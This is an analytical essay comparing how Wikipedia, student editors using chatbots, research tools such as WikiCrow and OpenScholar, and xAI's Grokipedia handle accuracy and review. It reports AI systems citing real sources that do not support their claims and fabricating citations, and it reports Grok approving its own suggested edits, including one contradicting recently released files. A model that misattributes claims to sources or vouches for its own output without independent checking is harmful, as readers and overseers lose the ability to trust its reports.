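The top row shows the system's great success: far fewer bad edits by newcomers and people without accounts reached readers, and the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it follows from the design, because readers can't see an edit until someone approves it. But reviewers still had to reject most of the bad edits in the queue, rather than approve them and recognize the mistake later.

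The system did not improve the edits people wrote. The share that others rejected hardly changed, although some scholars had predicted that contributors would take more care if they knew that somebody would check their work.

The effect on participation is less clear. People without accounts made fewer edits once their changes no longer appeared immediately. The researchers write that this result is not significant under the stricter threshold they set because they were running many tests, but the p-value in their table, 0.003, is below that threshold of 0.00625, so the result probably deserves more weight than they give it. Growth in editing by all users also slowed, by 0.064 standard deviations a month. That result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance, but over a year the slowdown would add up to about three quarters of a standard deviation, more than any of the immediate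 changes in the table's bottom row.

Using records of nearly two million newcomers, the researchers estimated that before FlaggedRevs, 67 per cent of registered newcomers whose first edits nobody published returned for a second session. They estimated that the system reduced this by 2 per cent. This is reassuring after the evidence that fast rejection drove away newcomers on the English Wikipedia, though one more session within 60 days is a lenient measure of retention. The study could also have missed modest effects. For the monthly counts, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an immediate change of 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

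The averages combine Wikipedias with very different numbers of reviewers. German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights when the researchers checked, and edits from people without accounts waited a median of two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422, and the median wait was more than 13 days. Good edits wait along with bad ones, so if the Russian article on Drug X already said "a half" and a reader without an account corrected it, other readers could keep seeing the error for two weeks. The researchers did not count the errors that lasted longer because their corrections were waiting for review.

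The study also can't show whether the articles became more accurate. Reviewers look for vandalism and obvious mistakes, and they don't have to open the cited trial. If a reviewer approved "a half" and nobody later reverted it, the study would count it as a good edit.

By 2017, 24 Wikipedias had adopted FlaggedRevs. That April the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, stopped installing it on others, citing technical problems and the staff time it required. Volunteers complained about an awkward interface, and the software did not show contributors whether a reviewer had accepted their edits. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) reports that enthusiasm for FlaggedRevs fell greatly even though the system worked. The English Wikipedia uses a similar tool, Pending Changes, on a much smaller scale.

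### When the people at the top stay there

All of this assumes that the people with authority want an accurate encyclopedia, but they may come to care more about keeping control. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that as an organisation grows, a few early members take over its leadership and begin to serve their own interests. Shaw and Hill (2014) tested this in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, using every edit from 2004 to April 2010.

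The wikis fitted the iron law of oligarchy on all three of the study's tests. When a wiki's registered contributors increased about 2.7-fold, the odds of it appointing a new administrator fell by 19 per cent. As wikis grew, existing administrators did more of the administrative work and reverted more edits by experienced contributors. The study doesn't measure accuracy, and some of those contributors may have been wrong. It also leaves out Wikipedia itself, where Konieczny found many factors that slow or prevent oligarchy. Still, 683 wikis provide a lot of evidence that letting anyone join doesn't keep leadership positions open to new people.

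Croatian Wikipedia shows how much damage entrenched leaders can do. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. Its article on Jasenovac, a camp where Croatia's wartime fascist regime murdered Serbs, Jews and Roma, called it a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The article gave low death estimates from known Holocaust deniers the same weight as historians' figures. Checking the footnotes might not have revealed this bias, because every number may have had a source.

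In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) report that the group controlled the positions that should have restrained it. They interviewed 15 people from the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedias and the wider movement. For a time, one of the group's leaders was practically the only active bureaucrat, so nobody became an administrator without that person's approval. The group installed friendly checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data. Its members rigged elections with false accounts and agreed on positions in private chats, then presented them on the site as a consensus. An administrator used a policy against hate speech to block an editor who had complained of far-right bias.

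Editors had been complaining about Croatian Wikipedia since about 2007, and the Croatian and international press since 2010 (Smallbones, 2021, *Croatian Wikipedia*). Volunteers from across the Wikimedia movement eventually forced out the group of administrators, and a vote in November 2020 banned one of its leaders from every Wikimedia site. The Wikimedia Foundation published its *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* (2021) only after that. Its anonymous author, an outside expert on disinformation and a native speaker of Croatian, called the affair "project capture" and found that the administrators had deflected legitimate complaints by attacking the people who made them, among other tactics.

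The report partly blamed the 2003 decision to create separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian Wikipedias beside the existing Serbo-Croatian one, although their speakers can understand one another. Editors sorted themselves by nationality and lost the opponents who might have corrected them. The report recommended that the communities choose administrators jointly and consider merging again. It also criticised the movement's global procedure for resolving disputes, which had failed for years to fix the problem. A Foundation official admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risks of splitting a language community.

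Serbian Wikipedia also split off, but nobody captured it. Kharazian and colleagues compared it with Croatian Wikipedia because each was read on about four million devices a month and both covered subjects that attract nationalists. One of Serbian Wikipedia's founders recalled making almost anyone an administrator after a month of editing and a bureaucrat after two, which meant that no clique could control appointments. An editor said the community was split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. Serbian Wikipedia also had written rules for removing administrators and restricted the vote to established accounts. As of June 2021, Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators still had no procedure for removing one.

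A comparison of two Wikipedias based on 15 interviews cannot isolate why one was captured and the other wasn't. Serbian Wikipedia also had more active editors, 318 a month against 181 on the Croatian one, and people who lived through the Croatian takeover may remember its origins in ways that suit their side. A Wikipedia can also avoid capture and still be inaccurate. An early Serbian article on the Srebrenica massacre played down the killings before its editors began fighting over it. The Croatian case isn't unique, though. Editors have documented similar abuses by administrators on Azerbaijani Wikipedia, and in 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation banned 16 users in the Middle East and North Africa, including seven Arabic Wikipedia administrators, over what it described as conflict-of-interest editing.

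### Independence, expertise and the power to overrule

Croatian Wikipedia had a strong editorial hierarchy. Its administrators checked new edits closely and reverted the ones they disliked, much as a conscientious editor would. But they could overrule everyone else with almost no check on their own decisions, which looks like the most important difference between Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia. Expertise was available, and several Croatian historians told the news site Balkan Insight in 2018 that the encyclopedia was unreliable, but they had no power to change it.

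Someone who can overrule a decision is useful only if their judgment is independent. Undark's *Wikipedia Has a Language Problem. Here's How to Fix It* (2021) argues that crowdsourced checking works only when the crowd is large, diverse and independent enough. Five administrators who agree on an answer in a private chat provide only one opinion, which is also why Cochrane's two reviewers must not see each other's decisions. FlaggedRevs helps through a modest form of independence, because someone other than the writer looks at the edit first and can recognise an obscenity without special knowledge.

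The evidence for expertise is the weakest, mainly because the expert encyclopedias were too small or too specialised for a fair comparison. Expertise can still matter. An independent reviewer whom any colleague can overrule could still approve the original Drug X sentence if they knew nothing about migraine. Rejecting it takes someone who knows about the two later trials, or who knows enough to look for them.

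## What errors does AI put into reference text?

Wiki Education teaches newcomers, mostly university students editing articles as coursework, to write for Wikipedia. It brings in about 19 per cent of the English Wikipedia's new active editors. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, its staff began spot-checking newcomers' citations in case chatbots had made them up. In the first half of 2025 they saw more and more text with features typical of chatbot writing, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places, and set out to check whether it was accurate.

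### 178 flagged articles

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes an audit of all 3,078 new articles from the organisation's programmes since 2022. Sage Ross, the chief technology officer, ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178, about 6 per cent, all from after ChatGPT's launch. Staff then compared the flagged articles with the sources they cited.

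Only 7 per cent of the flagged articles, about a dozen, cited a source that didn't exist. But more than two thirds failed verification because they cited real, relevant-sounding sources that didn't contain the information attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

A chatbot might write that "Drug X reduces the risk of a migraine attack by a quarter and causes few side effects" and cite a real trial paper that supports the claim about migraine risk but never mentions side effects. The claim about side effects may still be true, but a checker who can't find it in the paper has to research it from scratch.

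About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month cleaning up the 178 articles. One person working full time for a month (say 160 hours) would have 54 minutes for each article, so half the staff probably spent several hours on each. Staff moved recent articles back to draft pages, cut others down to a few sentences and proposed the worst for deletion. They concluded that researching and writing the articles themselves would have been much quicker.

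Since autumn 2025, Wiki Education has run its participants' edits through Pangram almost immediately and emailed those whose text it flags. On past trends, the organisation expected about 25 per cent of that term's participants to add AI text to live articles, but only 5 per cent did. Its July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), puts the flag rate in its student programme at just above 10 per cent, down from a peak in spring 2025. The audit's lower figure of 6 per cent averages several years, including months before ChatGPT existed, so the difference doesn't mean the problem has grown.

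Staff now remove flagged text from live articles and ask the writer to confirm every claim by quoting the passage that supports it. If the writer can, staff may restore the text. This is a good test because it requires the writer to open the source, and it moves much of the work from staff to the person who caused it. Somebody still has to check each quotation against the source, since a careless writer could get the quotation from a chatbot too.

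At a panel that Wiki Education held in September 2026, Ross said that current models often get facts right and can point to useful sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when it has to match each claim to its source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, had always found some way in which students' flagged text failed verification. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), which reports the discussion, lists Pangram's chief executive among the panellists. Pangram has also donated its service to Wiki Education, so the organisation isn't a neutral judge of the detector, although its staff checked the citations themselves.

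### How often do people misquote their sources?

The audit's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. Staff did not check a matched sample of the 2,900 articles that Pangram passed, or of student articles from before ChatGPT. Beginners may cite badly even without using a chatbot. The staff also knew that Pangram had flagged every article they checked, which may have made them stricter.

Medical journals offer a human baseline. In research on these journals, a quotation error means citing a source that doesn't support the claim, whether or not the source's exact words are used. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations published between 1984 and 2022, almost entirely before chatbots were in use. They estimate that 16.9 per cent of quotations were wrong, including 8.0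 per cent with major errors. One major error was to state that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cite sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error was to write "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The rate of quotation errors hasn't improved since the 1980s. The same researchers' earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put it at 25.4 per cent, but they have since changed how they calculate it. Some studies report how many references they checked but not how many times the papers cited each one, and the researchers now estimate the missing number. This method gives a rate of 17.0 per cent for the older studies. Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 per cent.

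Journal error rates are per quotation, whereas Wiki Education's is per article. Suppose an article has 14 citations, each with an 8 per cent chance of a major error. If the errors are independent, the chance that the article contains at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁴, or 69 per cent. Errors probably cluster in the work of careless authors, which would leave more articles with none. Even so, "more than two thirds of articles failed verification" could describe the work of ordinary medical researchers. By the same arithmetic, Wunsch could probably find at least one failure in most long articles written by people.

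The audit also found that nearly all the citations in most of the flagged articles were bad. At the journals' overall rate, an article with 14 citations would have two or three bad ones. Wiki Education gives no count of sentences, so nobody can convert its "nearly every" into a percentage, but strict marking can't explain a gap this large.

Wikipedia's volunteers might do worse than journal authors, who are professionals. An AI system did better than the volunteers in the test that provides the most useful figure for Wikipedia.

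### Programs that read the papers first

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, built a program called PaperQA2 to answer questions from scientific papers. It turns a question into a keyword search, collects papers and splits them into passages. An LLM then summarises what the most promising passages say about the question and scores their relevance. The program uses the most relevant summaries to write an answer with citations. If it has found too little, it can search again or follow the references in a relevant paper.

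Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, used PaperQA2 as the basis for WikiCrow, which writes encyclopedia articles about human genes. WikiCrow wrote 240 articles on genes that already had a reasonably full Wikipedia article, at an average of about eight minutes and $4.48 each. Experts then graded statements from both sets without knowing which was which. This is how they judged the 340 valid ones:

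| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Valid statements | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| Unsupported, as a share of cited statements | 13.9% | 28.8% |

Almost three in ten of the cited statements on Wikipedia failed, twice the rate for the AI system WikiCrow. Some failures were mild. The researchers classed 16 of Wikipedia's 42 failures as attribution errors, meaning that another source in the article probably supported the statement or that the footnote led to something too broad, such as a database's front page. Without those, Wikipedia's rate drops to about 18 per cent, close to the journals', though the definitions differ. WikiCrow's rate drops to about 8 per cent on the same basis.

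FutureHouse tested its own product, but the grading was blind, which is a better safeguard than Wiki Education had. The test's main limitation is that the experts graded individual statements, fewer than two from each pair of articles. They could judge whether a sentence matched its source, but not whether an article had left out half the subject.

OpenScholar, developed by a team led by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), works in a similar way. Its library holds 45 million open-access papers cut into blocks of 250 words. The program retrieves relevant blocks, drafts an answer, writes up to three comments on the draft, searches again if needed, and revises. Finally, it checks the citations. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) found the program's citations about as accurate as those of human experts. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, fabricated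 78 to 90 per cent of its citations when it had to cite recent literature without OpenScholar's library.

The experiment also paired GPT-4o with OpenScholar's search and revision steps, which raised the correctness of its answers by 12 per cent. Sixteen scientists compared its answers with ones written by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. They preferred GPT-4o's answer about a third of the time when it worked alone and 70 per cent of the time with OpenScholar. Since the model was the same, the improvement must have come from the searching and revising.

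Preferring an answer doesn't show that it is accurate, though. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* reports that answers from the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447 words, while the human answers averaged 424. The developers attribute the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth, but an encyclopedia editor might have cut much of the extra material. The study, published in Nature in 2026, still concluded that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to Nature Asia (2026).

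### Why the results differ

WikiCrow's sentences mostly matched their sources, while nearly all the cited sentences in a typical flagged student article did not. The most likely reason is that WikiCrow starts from passages and writes what they support, whereas a chatbot asked only for an article can write a sentence from its training data and then attach a source on the same subject. That would produce the pattern Ross described, in which the fact may be right and the source relevant, but the source doesn't support the fact.

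OpenScholar's last step carries a little of the same risk. If a claim in the draft lacks a citation, the program searches the retrieved passages for one that it can cite. This is harmless if the passage supports the claim, but the claim was written before the program chose a passage to support it.

Search alone doesn't solve the problem. Ellia Lebleu, a doctoral student at the French research institute Inria, co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that has looked for AI text on Wikipedia since 2023. Lebleu told the magazine IEEE Spectrum in an October 2026 interview that AI text often cites a real source but misdescribes its contents. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the interview, adds an example from the project's own pages. AI-written passages in an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited German and French works that exist but are irrelevant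 to the point, and the French one is about a different organism.

PaperQA2's answers were more accurate when GPT-4 Turbo summarised and scored the passages, but using the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 for this step made them worse than skipping it. PaperQA2 also gained from declining to answer. On questions whose answers lay deep inside papers, it was right on 85 per cent of those it attempted, compared with 74 per cent for people who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science. But it declined 22 per cent of the questions, and over the whole set it did about as well as the people. The flagged articles should likewise have left out claims that no passage supported.

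Genes are also a convenient subject because each article covers the same headings, such as structure, function and clinical significance, and much of the evidence is in journal papers that a program can obtain. Much of the best scholarship in art history is in books, and Wunsch observed that chatbots favour free online sources over authoritative books and paywalled research. OpenScholar has a similar problem because it can retrieve only the abstract of a paper that isn't open access. If the two later trials of Drug X were behind a paywall, a program might cite the first one correctly but give it far too much weight.

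FutureHouse tried to automate the search for such conflicts with another program, ContraCrow, which looks for published evidence against each claim in a paper. In 93 biology papers, it reported an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper, and experts who read its evidence and reasoning agreed with 70 per cent of the contradictions they checked. Experts who judged claims from the same passages without seeing its reasoning agreed with it only 60 per cent of the time, and with each other 76 per cent of the time. ContraCrow might well find the later Drug X trials, but a person would still need to judge whether they conflict with the first.

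The people using the AI also differed. Engineers spent months tuning WikiCrow for one kind of article, whereas Wiki Education's students were new to Wikipedia and mostly seem to have pasted in chatbot output. The audit would also miss careful users, because if a student had checked each claim in a chatbot's draft and rewritten the text, Pangram might well not have flagged the article, leaving it among the 2,900 that nobody reviewed. The audit therefore describes pasted chatbot text and probably overstates the errors in AI-assisted writing generally.

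In autumn 2025, students in seven of Wiki Education's classes filled in an anonymous survey when they used AI. They called it helpful in 87 per cent of 102 responses, mostly for finding gaps in articles, locating sources and checking a draft against the assignment's requirements. None reported using it to draft text, but Wiki Education had just told them not to, so students who did would probably not have said so.

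Companies have since replaced the models behind all these measurements. Students submitted the audited articles between 2022 and 2025, and WikiCrow and OpenScholar date from 2024. The evidence from 2026 is mostly the impressions of experienced people. In June, Jimmy Wales said that newer models hallucinate less but the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). In July, Wiki Education still found that text Pangram flags is very likely to fail verification. A blind test of a current model against volunteers, on subjects other than genes, would be better evidence than either.

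### When good prose stops being a clue

Wikipedia's editors have never had time to open every source. As Ross explained to the panel, they judged newcomers partly by their writing, because someone who wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject had usually done some reading. It was a rough guide, and patrollers trusted some hoaxes because they were well formatted. But it saved a lot of work, since good encyclopedic prose took effort to write. Chatbots now produce that prose for people who have read nothing, including people who want to promote a product in a neutral tone.

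Most of the edits that Wiki Education reverted during its clean-up had seemed acceptable on a quick read. Its staff proposed deleting some articles because the content was entirely made up, but other editors removed several of the deletion notices. Wiki Education attributed this to differing opinions about AI, though some of those editors may have removed the notices because the articles looked tidy and had footnotes.

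WikiProject AI Cleanup began by looking for bad prose. One of its founders told 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that they had noticed "unnatural writing that showed clear signs of being AI-generated". Early chatbots often used phrases such as "stands as a testament", which made their text easy to spot. By 2025 the signs were subtler patterns in sentence structure, which are weak evidence on their own, so volunteers also began to look at behaviour. For example, an editor who posts five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes probably didn't write them.

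An editor who tidies up odd phrases but leaves unsupported claims in place may make things worse. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing warns that removing the signs without fixing the underlying problems can make AI text harder to detect. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide describes editors who repeatedly fixed made-up details and mismatched sources in an article without realising that the errors had a common cause. Had they known, they could have checked the rest of the article and its author's other work.

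### What a detector can and cannot show

A detector can restore some of the lost warning by estimating, from patterns in the wording, how likely it is that an AI system wrote a text. Unlike a plagiarism checker, it can't point to a matching document, as guidance from the University of Kentucky explains, so an accused writer has nothing concrete to dispute. It also doesn't check the cited source, so a flag on the Drug X article would give an editor a reason to look at the trial but wouldn't show whether the trial supports the sentence.

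When AI text is rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the articles a detector flags. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set detectors to flag no more than 1 per cent of human-written articles by mistake. The detectors flagged over 5 per cent of new English Wikipedia articles. If they flagged 5 articles in 100, up to about one of the five would be a false alarm. That error rate is tolerable for estimating how much AI text there is, but not for banning all five writers.

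Pangram seems less prone to false positives. It flagged none of the student work from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch. It did make errors on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose, and Wiki Education now strips out formatting before submitting text. Some other flags correctly identified AI-written text that students had not generated themselves but had copied from an existing article to edit.

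Nobody knows how much AI-written text Pangram misses. Old articles can be used to measure false alarms because humans certainly wrote them, but there is no comparable set of recent articles that are known to be AI-written and typical of what people post. Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure what Pangram misses, and it worries about tools that disguise AI text. The fall in its flag rate may therefore be due partly to participants pasting in less AI text and partly to their disguising it better. Its emails probably helped, since some participants removed their own text after receiving one.

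The same doubt applies to the estimates for Wikipedia as a whole. Lebleu worked with Pangram's makers and found that it flagged about 20 per cent of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 to 16 per cent in early 2026. Lebleu considers these cautious minimums, and doesn't know whether the drop reflects new rules or newer models that Pangram could not yet detect. The figures come from Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written summary of the IEEE Spectrum interview. Nobody read the summary before publication, so anyone relying on the figures should check the interview.

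Wikipedia's volunteers treat a flag from an AI detector as a reason to investigate. Their guide says that a detector's result should never be the only evidence against an editor, and that a high score alone doesn't justify deleting a page without discussion. Wiki Education likewise uses flags to choose which text a person should check.

An article may cite sources that are themselves AI-generated. A detector won't catch this if a human editor wrote the sentence, and comparing the claim with its source won't catch it if the page says what the sentence claims. The page may be right, but the footnote gives no reason to believe it. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites whose content is largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references and footnotes lead to 2,187 of these sites. Truong's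 *IA et faux médias* (2026) describes a moderation tool, built with Next, to help editors deal with such sites. Wikimédia France, the French association that supports Wikipedia, announced the tool in November 2026.

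## What happens when the AI is also the editor?

Volunteers decide whether AI-written text stays in a Wikipedia article, but on Grokipedia an LLM makes that decision. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the online encyclopedia on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers too liberal. xAI's model, Grok, wrote or adapted the 885,279 articles the site had at launch, and the site now has more than six million. Readers can ask Grok to edit an article but can't edit it themselves.

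### The path of a correction

*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes how Grokipedia handles suggested corrections. Suppose its article on Drug X says that the drug cuts the risk of a migraine attack by half, and a reader knows that the trial found a reduction of a quarter. The reader logs in, highlights the sentence and fills in a form with the correction and a source. The suggestion joins a queue as "in review". Grok then approves or rejects it, with written reasons. Once Grok has changed the article, the status becomes "implemented". Each article's public log lists the suggestions and their outcomes.

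On Grokipedia, no other person has to agree to a change that a reader suggests, and no one can overrule Grok from the page. A writer for Prospect found that the site had invented the subtitle of their first book. The writer could suggest a correction and cite a source, but only Grok could check the claim and fix the entry.

*Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes a more ambitious request. Savage had published a blog post about errors in Grokipedia's article on him. Belmont, a pseudonymous and experienced Wikipedia editor who had already suggested over 100 changes to Grokipedia, asked Grok to read the post, confirm that it was accurate and make the corrections. Grok then had to decide whether to trust Savage's account of himself, which of his complaints were right and how to reword the article. On Wikipedia, editors would argue about each of those decisions in public.

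Whether Grok accepts an edit can also depend on how a reader phrases the request. Grok rejected one suggestion as unnecessary, then accepted a similar one in different words, according to *Grokipedia update editing mess*. People who want to slant an article could keep rephrasing their request until Grok accepts it. People do this to human editors too, but a Wikipedia administrator who notices can block the person doing it.

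### Grok reviews its own suggestions

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, studied Grokipedia's edit log from the site's launch to January 2026. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok's own suggestions jumped in December and came to make up more than three quarters of all suggestions. Many seemed to come from the day's news or trending topics on X, Musk's social network. Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70 per cent of the ones people made.

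Some of the rejections look like sensible editing. Grok suggested adding to the article on Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of the US Congress, that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, but rejected the addition as a minor personal conflict that would distract from more notable events. But on 31 January, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although the batch released the day before mentioned him several times. CJR doesn't report what Grok decided about that suggestion.

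Grok's review of its own suggestions is less independent than Cochrane's double review, because a model that lacks a fact when it writes a suggestion may well still lack it when it reviews that suggestion. A second look can still help if the model searches for new evidence. The acceptance rates don't show how much the second look helped here, because they count wrong decisions along with right ones.

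### Five months without a decision

In those early months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. Then DiResta and Robertson noticed that some had been in review for more than six weeks. They wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they tried a dull one, suggesting an edit to say that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had begun selling shares to the public. Other readers had been suggesting the same edit since the day after the sale on 12 June, and they were still waiting too.

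To find pages with a lot of activity, the researchers entered the 10,000 most common title words into the site's search box, which lists the most-viewed pages whose titles contain a given word. This gave them over 300,000 pages. In their sample, 34,519 pages had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggestions. No page had a decision dated within the previous three months. On the ChatGPT article, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April and decided nothing since. Decisions had also stopped on the largest political articles and on one about a second-division football club, so an article's subject can't explain the halt.

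To check whether Grok was still changing articles without recording it, DiResta and Robertson looked for pages that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had saved both before and after 24 April. They found about 480, and the text of every one was unchanged. This is good evidence of a general freeze, but a sample can't establish that "not one of its six million articles" had changed, as The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* reported.

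The researchers don't think spam overwhelmed the system, because 97 per cent of submissions were tagged as factual updates, and Grok had approved or implemented 76.5 per cent of those before the freeze. The tag is weak evidence, since the Tow Center had found spam, vandalism and political slanting among the suggestions, and a tag applied to nearly everything can't separate these from honest corrections. The timing is more convincing, because Grok's own suggestions stopped in stages between March and mid-April, before its decisions did. That looks more like somebody switching off parts of the system than like spam overwhelming it.

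By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People were still submitting about 216 a week, which would add only about 3,000 between the freeze and the article's publication. If both figures cover the same pages, most of the backlog must date from before 24 April, so some readers' suggestions were already being left waiting while the queue still looked fast to others.

A few enthusiasts lost the most. Thirteen users had made 42.6 per cent of all the human suggestions, and one of them had submitted more than 8,000. One frequent contributor wrote that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would be fixed.

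Errors in a frozen encyclopedia also reach people who never visit it. A March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, which makes search marketing tools, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems such as ChatGPT, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. Grokipedia's own page counts are hard to believe. They show 83 million views for the article on Barack Obama alone, while the analytics firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits to the whole site in June. Automated programs probably account for many of the views.

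DiResta and Robertson couldn't tell whether xAI was preparing a new version or had given up. Updates resumed in late September, and on 30 September the company released version 0.3 with a redesigned home page. Grok is again acting on readers' requests.

### A record that people can contest

On Wikipedia, anyone can compare two versions of an article, see who made each change and read the argument about it. An analysis in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which DiResta and Robertson quote, credits this openness with making bias "visible and contestable". Bias can be visible without being contestable, since a reader may be able to see that Grok rejected a correction and still have nobody to complain to. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta writes from personal experience that she can put counter-evidence to Wikipedia's human editors and appeal, whereas on Grokipedia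 it isn't clear that the bot will take it into account. DiResta is not a neutral observer, because the Grokipedia article about her has repeated conspiracy theories about her former research team.

Grokipedia's log has the advantage of including a reason for every decision, whereas a Wikipedia patroller who reverts an edit with one click may give hardly any explanation. But the reason an LLM writes may not be what produced its decision, as the contradictory rulings on similar requests suggest. The log is also hard to use. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, a report on the version released in November 2025, describes a tiny pop-up that readers had to scroll through by hand, with no way to sort the entries or see where in the article Grok had made a change.

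The log later became unreliable as well. On 14 March 2026 Grokipedia appears to have rewritten its articles in bulk. The software ties each suggestion to the passage the reader highlighted, and many of those passages could no longer be found after the rewrite. The software then relabelled earlier approvals as rejections, with the message "Highlighted section not found". In the first week after launch, Grok had approved ten edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. The 76.5 per cent approval rate may therefore be too low, if the researchers calculated it from the current log.

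Nobody could have discovered the relabelling from Grokipedia alone. DiResta and Robertson found it by comparing the live log with a copy the Tow Center had made from a public feed of edits. An outside archive is a simple protection against an editor that can rewrite the record, but keeping one became harder when the feed stopped working at some point between mid-January and early March.

### More footnotes, or fewer?

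*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) is the largest study of what Grokipedia's articles contain. Triedman, a part-time contractor for an arm of the Wikimedia Foundation, and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 of the articles, 99.8 per cent of the total, in the three days after the launch. They matched them by title with Wikipedia's articles from the same week, cut both into short overlapping passages, and used a program to score how similar the passages were in meaning.

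About 56 per cent of the articles had a notice saying that Grokipedia had adapted them from Wikipedia. Their similarity scores averaged 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The rest averaged 0.77, but some of those were copies too. The article on an Indian power station had no notice, yet it reproduced Wikipedia's text down to the error "Commissioned on 1996". Such copies repeat Wikipedia's mistakes and won't include its later corrections unless a person or Grok copies them over. A small change that matters, such as replacing "a quarter" with "a half" in the Drug X article, would also hardly affect the similarity score.

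The researchers found that Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations as Wikipedia. Other studies seem to contradict this. Taha Yasseri compared about 1,800 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia versions and found that Grokipedia's were less densely referenced. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) counted 257,486 citations on Grokipedia and 336,686 on Wikipedia.

Yasseri's result is consistent with the doubling because Grokipedia's articles are much longer. If a Wikipedia article has 1,000 words and 20 citations, and Grokipedia's version has 4,000 words and 40 citations, Grokipedia has twice as many citations in total but half as many per word. A randomly chosen sentence in Grokipedia's version is then less likely to have a footnote.

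Density can't explain the result in *Epistemic Substitution*, which also compared totals. The choice of articles probably does. Across the whole corpus, many Wikipedia articles are short and have few references, so Grok could easily double the number. A sample with more of Wikipedia's best-documented articles would start with many more references. The date matters too. Grokipedia's text changed after those first three days, and a count made after the March rewrite could differ from both.

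The studies also disagree about which encyclopedia relies more on scholarship. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. In *Epistemic Substitution*, academic sources made up about 27 per cent of Wikipedia's citations and 10 per cent of Grokipedia's. The number of academic websites is a poor measure of academic citations, because one site may be cited a thousand times as often as another, and the top 100 accounted for less than a third of each encyclopedia's citations. Wikipedia's editors also often cite a paper by its DOI, a permanent identifying code, and a count that left those out would miss much of Wikipedia's scholarship. The figures from *Epistemic Substitution* are probably the better guide.

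There is more agreement that Grok is less careful about its sources. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of often-discussed sources, and they rate some "generally reliable" or "generally unreliable" and blacklist others. Triedman and Mantzarlis applied this list to both encyclopedias, along with quality scores for news sites that outside researchers had combined from several expert ratings.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
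|---|---|---|
| Citations of "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations of "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations of sites that outside raters scored 0.6 or more out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Articles with a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Articles with a blacklisted source, where Grokipedia has no adaptation notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

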